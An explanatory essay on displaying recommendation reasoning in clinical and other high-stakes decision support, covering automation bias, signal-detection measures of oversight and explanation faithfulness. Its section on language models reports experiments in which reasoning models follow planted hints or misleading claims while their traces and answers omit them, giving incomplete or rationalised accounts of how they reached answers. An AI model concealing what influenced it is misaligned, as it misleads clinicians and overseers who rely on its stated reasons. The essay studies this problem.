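# Showing the reasoning behind recommendations in high-stakes decision support

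## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

A decision-support system recommends an action or a judgement and leaves the decision to a person. Doctors use such systems to set drug doses and read scans, air traffic controllers use them to keep aircraft apart, and some courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. An error in these settings can lead to someone's death or loss of liberty. Designers disagree about how much of the reasoning behind a recommendation the user needs to see.

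Suppose a hospital doctor has used the same dosing tool for six years. The tool recommends a dose for each patient on a blood thinner. A panel beside the dose lists the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, the rule that combined them and the margin of uncertainty. The doses are nearly always right and the panel looks the same every time, so the doctor no longer reads it. One day the tool uses a three-week-old kidney result and recommends too high a dose. The panel shows the date of the result, which would expose the error, but only if the doctor reads it.

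The panel shows the recommendation reasoning, which is the inputs, logic, evidence and uncertainty that led the system to this particular recommendation. Should a tool like this show its reasoning every time, even to someone who knows it well and has found it reliable? One answer is yes, because the stakes are high and nobody knows in advance which recommendation will be bad. The other is that the tool should show it selectively, because attention is scarce. Reading the panel takes time from the patient, and if people don't read it, it clutters the screen.

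The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US report on combining people and AI in military operations, describes two views on when to show a system's reasoning. Some researchers expect real-time display to become more necessary with systems that learn, because users' understanding of a system becomes outdated as it changes. Others think that people under time pressure are too overloaded to review the reasoning as they work, and should get it beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a debriefing. The committee did not settle the question and asked for research on which information to give continuously, in sequence or on demand.

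The disagreement is mostly about facts. Always showing the reasoning makes sense if people keep reading it, or at least glance at the part that matters, after years of finding nothing wrong. Showing it only in some cases requires that either the user or the system can tell which ones need checking. The doctor in the example had no sign that this case did, since nothing about the dose seemed odd.

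### Advice and action

All of this concerns tools that advise. An insulin pump that adjusts its own rate is different, because nobody approves each adjustment. People may still supervise a system that acts alone by setting its goals, watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the most extreme case, which the National Academies call on-the-loop control, the system works so fast, or handles so many cases, that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens. Showing the reasoning can help people monitor such a system or investigate it later, but it can't help them decide on each action, because they don't make those decisions.

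In decision support, a wrong recommendation usually causes harm because a person accepts it, so showing that person the reasoning before they decide could change the outcome. The boundary between decision support and a system that acts alone is blurry in practice. If a recommendation takes effect unless the user objects within ten seconds, and the user is busy with something else, the system is effectively acting alone.

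### Four things people call transparency

The word "transparency" has many uses in this field. The National Academies mention organisational, process, data, algorithmic and decision transparency before settling on the understandability and predictability of the system. For the question of what belongs on the screen, it helps to separate four arrangements, here applied to the dosing tool:

- Always-on display. The panel appears with every dose and the doctor does nothing to summon it.
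- On-demand display. The doctor sees the dose and can open the panel with one tap.
- A record for later review. The hospital stores the inputs, the software version and the logic behind each dose, so that a colleague or an investigator can reconstruct it months afterwards.
- General documentation. The manufacturer describes the data behind the tool, the tests it went through and the patients for whom it works badly.

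People often argue for one of these and conclude in favour of another. If a patient has a right to learn why she received a particular dose, that is a good reason to keep a record, which takes none of the doctor's attention at the bedside. It's a much weaker reason to put a panel in front of the doctor every time. Documentation can include a warning that the tool does poorly in patients with failing kidneys, but it can't show that today's dose is based on an old blood test.

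Always-on and on-demand displays may contain the same information, but users have to open an on-demand display themselves. It therefore helps only those who already suspect a problem or who check by habit. An adaptive display shows or hides the reasoning automatically, depending on the case, the workload or the user's state. For example, it might stay closed for routine doses and open when an input is out of date. A display's transparency level is how much it reveals once it is open, regardless of when it appears.

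The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which looks backward to the logic and factors behind an action or recommendation. The dosing panel has elements of both, because the tool has already computed the recommendation being explained but the doctor has yet to decide. In fast-moving work, the committee expects explanations to help mainly by improving the user's mental model, meaning their working idea of how the system behaves, which then helps with later decisions. If so, repeating an explanation should become less useful as the user learns the tool. After six years, the doctor knows that the dose depends on kidney function but still needs to see the details that change from patient to patient, such as the date on the test.

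### How people go wrong with advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight relative to other information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a doctor might notice that a patient is unusually frail but still prescribe the standard dose because the tool recommends it.

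Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no prompt. For commission errors, *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of heart traces that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%. For omission errors, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no such software.

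Omission errors limit what a display of reasoning can do, because a panel attached to each recommendation appears only when there is a recommendation. If a tool fails to flag a dangerous combination of drugs, the doctor has no panel to read, whether the design is always-on or on-demand. A screen listing what the system had checked and found harmless might help in these cases, but it would have to show something for every prescription.

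Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Checking a good tool less often than a bad one is not necessarily complacent. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty were complacent because they failed to intervene when their navigation system malfunctioned, and let the ship drift off course for a day or more until it ran aground. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending, which are ordinary conditions in hospital work with a good tool.

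In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, including the failure to monitor it, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Disuse in this sense includes the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers outright. Experimenters now often use the words more narrowly. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), for example, uses "misuse" for accepting wrong advice and "disuse" for rejecting right advice. By these definitions, the doctor who gives the overdose misuses the tool, and a colleague who halves a correct dose on a hunch disuses it.

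Misuse in the narrow sense doesn't prove automation bias, because the doctor might have reached the same wrong dose without the tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds that researchers disagree on whether to count such cases as overreliance. On the traditional view, anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice has relied on it too much. A newer view excludes cases where the person was already wrong, and looks only at whether people rightly switch to the system's answer or rightly keep their own. To apply the newer view, an experimenter has to know what people thought before they saw the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. This procedure shows the influence of the advice, but it makes the experiments less like the hospital, where the doctor never writes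 down a dose before the tool offers one.

Two more concepts, workload and situation awareness, describe the state of the person doing the checking. Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. An air traffic controller managing fifteen aircraft has less capacity to spare for a panel of reasoning than one managing three. Researchers often measure workload by asking people to rate it, and participants in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* rated theirs from 1 to 10 after each decision. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, according to the engineer Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies use. An anaesthetist has situation awareness if they see a patient's blood pressure falling, recognise internal bleeding and expect to need blood within minutes.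 A panel of reasoning might improve the anaesthetist's awareness of the tool but reduce their awareness of the patient, because they have to divide their attention between the two.

### Measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad

A doctor who agrees with the tool 95% of the time might be carefully checking an excellent tool, or might have stopped checking. The agreement rate doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether a new panel has helped, because people might agree more often for good reasons or bad ones.

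Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the perception of faint signals, offers a way to separate these possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a way to think about human oversight of AI. Applied to advice, it sorts every decision into one of four boxes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
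|---|---|---|
| The user accepts it | Hit | False alarm (misuse) |
| The user rejects it | Miss (disuse) | Correct rejection |

Accepting a wrong recommendation counts as a "false alarm", even though no alarm sounds, because the user has in effect answered "yes, this is right". The hit rate, H, is the share of right recommendations that the user accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong recommendations that the user accepts, so the correct rejection rate is 1 − F.

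The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations look sounder on average, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The user accepts whatever looks sound enough to pass a threshold, called the criterion. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the two standard measures that follow from this picture:

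d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make on the user. When d′ is zero, the user can't tell right advice from wrong. Bias, c, is the distance of the user's threshold from the midpoint between those two averages. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means the user leans towards rejecting it.

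The separation matters because the remedies differ. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors who spot fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in their threshold for calling an item faulty, and remedies have worked that would have failed if the cause were the inspectors' eyesight.

Suppose a hospital adds a reasoning panel to its dosing tool. In this invented example, doctors accept 85% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones before the change. Afterwards they accept 92% of right ones and still 50% of wrong ones. Since z(0.50) is 0, only the hit rate contributes to either measure. Sensitivity rises from z(0.85), about 1.04, to z(0.92), about 1.41, and bias goes from about −0.52 to about −0.70.

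The doctors now score much better at telling right advice from wrong, but they catch no more errors than before. All of the gain comes from accepting correct recommendations that they used to reject. This benefits patients, because rejecting a correct dose can also hurt them, but people who ask for on-screen reasoning as a safeguard usually want it to help doctors catch errors.

A second imaginary panel, panel B, is a useful comparison with this one, panel A. Panel B does not change the hit rate but reduces the acceptance of wrong advice to 36%. The counts are based on 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

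| | H | F | d′ | c | Right advice accepted (of 900) | Wrong advice caught (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No panel | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.04 | −0.52 | 765 | 50 |
| Panel A | 0.92 | 0.50 | 1.41 | −0.70 | 828 | 50 |
| Panel B | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.39 | −0.34 | 765 | 64 |

The two panels score almost the same on sensitivity. Panel A produces more correct decisions overall, 878 to panel B's 829, because right advice is much more common than wrong advice, but panel B stops 14 more bad doses. Which panel is better depends on how much worse it is to give a wrong dose than to turn down a right one, and neither d′ nor overall accuracy reflects that difference. Similarly, Benk (2026) points out that when analysts use AI to help identify suspects, a negative c raises the risk of false accusations even if accuracy stays high.

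With panel A, c became more negative even though the doctors accepted exactly as much wrong advice as before. In the model, right advice came to look more convincing while wrong advice looked the same, so the midpoint between them moved and the doctors' threshold stayed where it was. This change in c is also easy to misread as greater credulity. To know whether a display catches errors, one has to look at the correct rejection rate itself. The example is hypothetical, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports the same pattern of higher hit rates and higher d′ with no change in correct rejections.

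Results from these measures are hard to compare across studies, partly because experimenters count different cases. Some compute the hit rate over every recommendation. Berger and colleagues count only the cases where the person's unaided answer conflicts with the system's, on the grounds that agreement is uninformative when the person would have given that answer anyway. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, people in such conflicts accepted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Those figures give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, a clear lean towards rejecting advice. Including the cases where the same people already agreed with the system would have made them look far more compliant.

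Labels also vary, and a researcher who thinks of oversight as detecting faulty outputs may treat the fault as the signal, so that catching an error counts as a hit. This leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. The theory also assumes that the two sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect, and researchers can't test it with simple accept-or-reject data. If the spreads differ, d′ shifts with the user's bias, so part of an apparent gain in sensitivity may come from a change in the user's willingness to agree.

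The hardest problem in studying familiar, reliable tools is that the false-alarm rate depends only on the cases where the tool is wrong, which are rare. To get enough of these cases, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used a simulated adviser that was wrong on 25 of the 100 trials in each block. A dosing tool that errs once in a thousand recommendations would have to make 25,000 recommendations to produce as many errors.

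## What a display of reasoning contains and whether it is accurate

The dosing tool's panel lists the inputs, a rule and a margin of uncertainty, but a tool can explain a recommendation in many other ways. Some would help the doctor notice the old kidney result, and others would make the dose look safer than it is. It also matters whether the panel describes what really produced the dose, which designers can so far guarantee for only some kinds of software.

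### One recommendation in seven forms

MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, was one of the first systems to explain its advice. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards through these rules. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could establish what it was, then asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed.

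*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category, along with three facts already established and the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for one family of bacteria and weak evidence (0.1) for a particular organism outside it. Typing WHY again moves up a step, to the reason the category is needed. Typing HOW moves down, to the basis for a fact. For one of the three facts, MYCIN cites another rule. For a second, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

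MYCIN takes these answers from a log that it builds as it runs. Each entry records a goal, the rules MYCIN tried, and why any of them failed. MYCIN can therefore also explain why it did not reach a conclusion, but only if the doctor thinks to ask.

A rule trace is a list of the rules a system applied. To compare it with other ways of showing reasoning, suppose that the patient in the hospital example weighs 80 kg and that the tool recommends 80 mg of the blood thinner twice a day. The tool uses a kidney function of 62, from the blood test three weeks ago. A test today would give 24, and the right dose below 30 is 80 mg once a day. All the numbers are invented.

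| Form | What the panel might show | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | Weight 80 kg. Kidney function 62 (test of 2 March). Above 30, so 1 mg per kg twice a day. | The inputs, their dates and the rule |
| Feature attribution | Average daily dose 120 mg. Kidney function +30, weight +14, age −4. | Whether the factors that counted most ought to count |
| Similar past cases | Of 50 similar patients, 47 received this dose and one bled. | Whether those patients resemble this one |
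| Counterfactual | With kidney function below 30: 80 mg once a day. | Which input would change the dose, and by how much it would have to differ |
| Stated confidence | 96% | Over many cases, whether about 96% of such doses are right |
| Cited evidence | Links to the dosing guideline and the blood test | Whether the sources are current and support the dose |
| Written rationale | "Kidney function is adequate, so the standard weight-based dose is appropriate." | Each factual claim, against the patient's record |

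Only the rule trace and the link to the blood test show the doctor the date. The attribution is accurate, since kidney function did raise the dose, but it doesn't show that the kidney figure is out of date. The similar cases are misleading because the tool searches for patients with a kidney function near 62. Those patients are much healthier than this one, so their good outcomes give false reassurance. The confidence figure is also misleading if the tool computes it from the old result. The counterfactual doesn't show the date either, but it identifies kidney function as the measurement to look up, which may be enough for a doctor who knows that the patient has been vomiting all week.

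A designer can often display the same model's reasoning in several forms. Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* describes a maintenance aid that advises whether to replace a part of a hydraulic system. One version showed a graph of feature weights, another showed decision rules and a third showed both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that seeing the rationale helped the 24 engineering students who used all three.

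### Goals, rationale and predicted outcomes

Displays also differ in subject matter. In 2014, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, a scheme for deciding what to tell people who supervise robots and software agents. It takes the three parts of Endsley's definition of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) and applies them to the machine:

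- Level 1 is the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind that action, including the constraints the system took into account.
- Level 3 is what the system predicts will happen, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty.

For the dosing tool, level 1 would show the dose and its purpose, level 2 would show the kidney function, weight and rule, and level 3 would perhaps show the expected drug concentration tomorrow and the risk of bleeding.

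*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) collects the wording that experimenters put on the screen. In a task about routing a military convoy, the simplest display read "Change to convoy path recommended". A fuller one added the reason, dense fog, and the fullest added that the fog report was an hour old. The experimenters noted that the time seemed to create ambiguity for the operators. The operators had to decide for themselves whether the report still held, as a doctor would with the date on the kidney result.

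Other displays use pictures. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, built three versions of a map on which a small robot vehicle follows a squad of soldiers. The first showed the vehicle's current status, the second added the regions that would help or hinder it, and the third added its projected status and the uncertainty.

The model's three levels need not build on one another. Bhaskara notes that its developers thought someone short of time might need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. Showing only those two may suit a convoy, but on the dosing panel it would remove the kidney result and keep a prediction computed from it.

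A display's level doesn't tell a reader exactly what was on the screen. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) found that interfaces built on the model were inconsistent, and that a single interface could present information from one level at another. This makes it hard to say what an experiment on "level 2" tested, and may help explain why researchers disagree about whether the evidence supports the model. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that operators consistently did better as agents became more transparent, while Skraaning and colleagues call the evidence for the model's predictions "not compelling".

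### Seeing into the tool or through it

Skraaning and colleagues, writing about nuclear plants, also separate two opposing meanings of "transparent". Seeing into automation means that the operator can see its goals, activities and inner workings. Most people in the field want this when they ask for transparency. Seeing through automation means that the technology works so smoothly that the operator hardly notices it and seems to deal directly with the task. Surgeons operating through a robot might want this second kind, because attending to the robot distracts them from the patient.

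Hiding automation is dangerous if it can fail. Skraaning and colleagues interpret the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example of this. The aircraft had an automatic function, MCAS, that could push the nose down, and its developers deliberately designed it so that pilots would not notice it working.

A tool that gives advice can't be invisible, because somebody has to read the advice, but it can still give most of its screen to the task. For example, instead of explaining a recommended dose, it could plot the patient's kidney function over the past two months. If the plot showed a decline and the latest result was three weeks old, a doctor would have good reason to order a new test, without learning anything about how the tool works. A better display of the patient's data may therefore provide some of what people hope to get from displayed reasoning.

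### Whether the explanation matches the computation

Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed explanation reflects what produced the recommendation. A rule trace lists the steps that the program executed, so it is faithful unless the software that prints it has bugs. MYCIN's explanations were English translations of the same rules it ran.

A faithful trace can still leave out what a doctor most wants to know, such as the justification for a rule. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that the rules in the program MYCIN condense an underlying account of disease, and that only this account can justify them. The dosing trace shows that the tool changes the dose at a kidney function of 30, but not why the limit is 30 or whether it makes sense for a patient with very little muscle, in whom the usual blood test overestimates kidney function.

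Many modern tools learn from data and have no written rules to display. Their output depends on thousands or billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Attribution methods approximate such a model from outside. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard ones, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that roughly reproduces the results near that case. SHAP uses Shapley values, a mathematical method for dividing a payment fairly among people who earned it together. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order of adding them. In practice, it usually has to estimate that average.

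These methods can give different reasons for the same output, which researchers call the disagreement problem. It can arise even when both calculations are exact. Suppose that a hospital tool scores the risk that a patient will deteriorate:

score = 40 if breathing is fast or oxygen is low (or both), plus 15 if the heart rate is high

A patient has all three signs, so the score is 55. One reasonable method is to remove each sign in turn and record how far the score drops. Another is to use Shapley values.

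| | Drop when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 0 | 20 |
| Low oxygen | 0 | 20 |
| High heart rate | 15 | 15 |

Removing either fast breathing or low oxygen changes nothing, because the other still earns the 40 points. By this method, only heart rate matters. The Shapley calculation credits the 40 points to whichever of the two breathing signs is added first. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets 20 points, and heart rate ranks last. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and a nurse who sees "main factor: heart rate" can't tell which one the panel shows. In practice, developers must also define what removing an input means, since every patient has a heart rate. Substituting the hospital average can give a different ranking from substituting a healthy value.

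Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, show the problem with output from a tool built on real hospital records, which predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient's vital signs will trigger an early-warning alarm. For one patient, two methods each listed three main factors behind the same correct prediction. The first method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the alarm, which the second method did not list at all. This comparison shows which list was right about the patient, but not which was faithful to how the model made its prediction. The model might have reached the correct prediction from the less relevant signs, in which case the second list would have been the faithful one.

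### What language models leave out

A tool built on a language model can give its reasons in fluent sentences. But the same model generates those sentences, and nothing in how it works ensures that they describe how it reached the recommendation. Reasoning models are a partial exception. They write out a long working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and the trace can shape the answer because the model builds on what it has already written. But factors that don't appear in the trace can also shape the answer.

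Researchers test whether a reasoning trace discloses what influenced a model's answer by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause and used another language model to judge whether the trace acknowledged it. Across 41,832 runs, including those without hints, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

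How often the model acknowledged a hint in its traces depended heavily on the type of hint. The rate was 79.4% for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. This is a concern for medicine because the two types acknowledged less often resemble common influences there, namely an eminent colleague's view and an earlier entry in the notes.

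The exact percentages depend on the method. Judging the same traces in a different way raises Young's overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which introduced the six types of hint, had found 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them harder to leave out. The judging and the version of the model may also have differed.

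A hospital user would usually see only the final answer, which discloses much less than the trace. In a cruder keyword count, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, found a similar gap with medical material. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions and gave them to three models. The sentence was either a made-up clinical claim or a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct. The assertion misled every model more than the made-up claim did. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the made-up claim and 49% after the assertion. The assertion moved GPT-5.4's answers by 71 percentage points when it came from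 an authority, but by only 4 when it came from the patient.

On a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the text mentioned the added sentence at all, including cases where the model had resisted it. The two models with visible traces left it out of 2% to 19% of their traces. Across all three models, 73% to 93% of answers didn't mention the bare assertion. Depending on the model, 61% to 88% of those answers had followed it. By contrast, most answers that didn't mention the false clinical claim were unaffected by it. A doctor therefore can't conclude much from finding no mention of an outside influence.

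They also showed that an influence can work through reasoning that never mentions it. They took 40 traces in which the smallest model had followed the misleading sentence without mentioning it, and cut each trace off at various points. They then attached the opening part to a copy of the question that omitted the misleading sentence and had the model finish. The model still drifted towards the wrong answer, so the partial reasoning must have carried the influence.

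Other experiments test whether the stated reasons affect the answer. Afolabi and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, then repeated each question with the material behind one stated reasoning step deleted at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 questions. Removing a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time. In one case, about a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, the model cited both. Its answer changed when the experimenters removed the heart defect but not when they removed the facial features.

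These results count less strongly against the displayed reasoning than the hint experiments do because, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out, deleting one step can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that overlaps with what remains. In the risk score above, removing fast breathing likewise changed nothing, although it was a good reason for concern. Strong diagnoses often rest on several signs that support the same conclusion. Overlap could also explain the most surprising result from Bolla and colleagues, that the cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). They suspect that the models used shortcuts and rationalised afterwards, but the models were mostly right on easy questions, which may have contained more clues than the models needed. Chance may also play a part, since the models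 that often changed their answers to an unaltered question would also change some after a deletion.

A faithful trace is also not necessarily medically correct. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but about 68% of its traces contained a clinical error. Those traces might have accurately recorded flawed reasoning, or they might have misdescribed how the model reached its diagnoses. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers test for flawed reasoning and unfaithful traces separately.

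### Whether an unfaithful rationale can still help

Faithfulness may matter less than all this suggests. A doctor cares more about whether the dose is right than about how the tool arrived at it. If the rationale cites a blood test and a guideline, the doctor can check both. People also judge a colleague's argument by its evidence, without asking whether it was what first convinced the colleague. Some of the intensive-care staff whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed treated alerts this way, and would examine the patient even if the explanation was poor. However, all the alerts they saw were correct, so the interviews don't show what would happen with a wrong one.

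The argument works when the evidence on the screen is enough to settle the question. If the guideline sets the dose by weight and kidney function, and the doctor has confirmed the guideline and both figures, then the dose is right regardless of how the model arrived at it. The doctor has in effect worked out the dose independently, which takes time.

Checking a rationale fails when the evidence supports the recommendation without settling it, because then the choice of evidence matters. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe a common error in medical records, in which a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis and colleagues copy it from note to note until it looks like established history. Suppose that a model recommends treatment because of such a diagnosis, and its rationale lists three real symptoms that fit. The doctor checks all three and confirms them, but the false diagnosis that produced the recommendation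 isn't on the list. Checking a rationale can catch false statements in it but is poor at catching omissions, which the hint experiments measured. Worse, the list directs the doctor's attention to the evidence that makes the recommendation look best.

Unfaithful rationales also mislead users about how the tool works. If the rationales always mention kidney function but the tool actually bases the dose on the patient's age, a doctor who has read hundreds of them will misjudge when the tool is likely to err.

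Showing the full reasoning trace would reduce the problem, at least for readers with time to read it. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a weaker language model look for answers that the misleading sentence had changed. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 78% of the changed answers from the best model's trace and at most 32% from any model's final answer. The 78% is probably too high, because they wrote the checking model's instructions after studying the same data. But the companies behind the leading models withhold the full traces, so a hospital that builds a tool on one of those models can't display them.

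### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions designers should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin prefers short lists of rules, small decision trees and scoring systems that add up a few points, because these models serve as their own explanations.

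Rudin thinks that simple models are usually no less accurate than complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences. It predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts that draws on far more information. If two models are equally accurate and only one is readable, there seems little reason to use the other in court.

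The reply is more convincing about scope. Individual pixels in a scan mean nothing by themselves, and nobody has a short list of rules for reading a page of clinical notes. Even with tidy data, making a model readable takes work. To make the hydraulic maintenance aid comprehensible, Rajabiyazdi and colleagues had to restrict the number of decision trees in the model, their depth and the number of inputs. Such restrictions may reduce accuracy, depending on the task, so a hospital would have to build both versions and compare them. For a dosing tool with half a dozen numerical inputs, the hospital should at least try the readable version before paying for an opaque one.

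Some tools can combine the two. Young describes a method in which a language model translates a question into computer code and the code produces the answer. In the hospital, a language model could find the patient's weight and kidney function in the notes, and an ordinary rule could calculate the dose from them. The model might still pick the wrong blood test, but the panel would show the test and its date as an input, and the doctor could compare them with the record. This only works if people can write the last step as a rule, as they can for most drug doses but not for a judgement such as whether a confused patient is well enough to go home.

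## Why people check familiar and reliable tools less

The doctor in the hospital example was not unusually careless in no longer reading the panel. Each correct dose made the doctor more confident that the next would be correct too. The doctor could therefore expect to gain less from checking the panel, turned to other work, and was hardly looking at the panel by the time the tool made a mistake.

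### What a check is worth

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that reading the panel takes 15 seconds and exposes 80% of wrong doses, and that the hospital would spend up to 50 hours of staff time to prevent one wrong dose. The value of reading the panel, measured in staff time, is then:

chance that the dose is wrong × 0.8 × 50 hours

A new user doesn't know how often the tool errs. If the user starts out thinking every error rate is equally likely, then after the tool recommends n correct doses in a row, the chance that the next one is wrong is 1/(n + 2). This rule comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

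| Correct doses in a row | Estimated chance that the next is wrong | Value of reading the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 4 hours |
| 98 | 1 in 100 | 24 minutes |
| 998 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| 9,998 | 1 in 10,000 | 14 seconds |

By the last row, reading the panel costs slightly more than it is worth, although the panel itself is as informative as ever.

It is also easier to spare fifteen seconds for a check on a quiet afternoon than when another patient is deteriorating. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They attribute automation bias partly to attention as well. Someone who follows wrong advice may have weighed the contrary evidence badly, or may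 have paid it too little attention to weigh it at all.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

People therefore scrutinize the errors of a very reliable tool the least, but this doesn't make the tool more dangerous overall. If a tool gets 10% of doses wrong, and doctors check every dose and catch 80% of the errors, they miss 200 errors in 10,000 doses. If a tool gets one dose in a thousand wrong and doctors check only one dose in 50, they miss almost all of its errors, but it makes only 10 errors in 10,000 doses.

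### How people divide their attention

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before anyone studied it in advice. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a report for NASA, started from the fact that people can look closely at only one instrument at a time, so an operator with several dials has to sample them in turn. A result from communications engineering suggests how often to look at each dial. If a signal contains no fluctuation faster than W cycles per second, 2W readings per second are enough to reconstruct it, so a fast-moving needle needs frequent looks and a slow one needs few. The experiments largely supported the simple theories of how often and how long people look at each dial.

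Senders and colleagues also proposed that the time until the next look depends on the last reading. For example, an operator might look again within seconds if a pressure is close to its limit, and after a minute if it isn't. They also noted that people eventually ignore repeated messages, which suggests that uncertainty partly controls attention. A doctor who has seen the dosing panel thousands of times has very little uncertainty about it. Only a few figures change, and the date is a small one. Motivation matters too. Senders and colleagues thought that instructions might lead people to watch signals that had become predictable, so a hospital could get some extra checking by asking for it.

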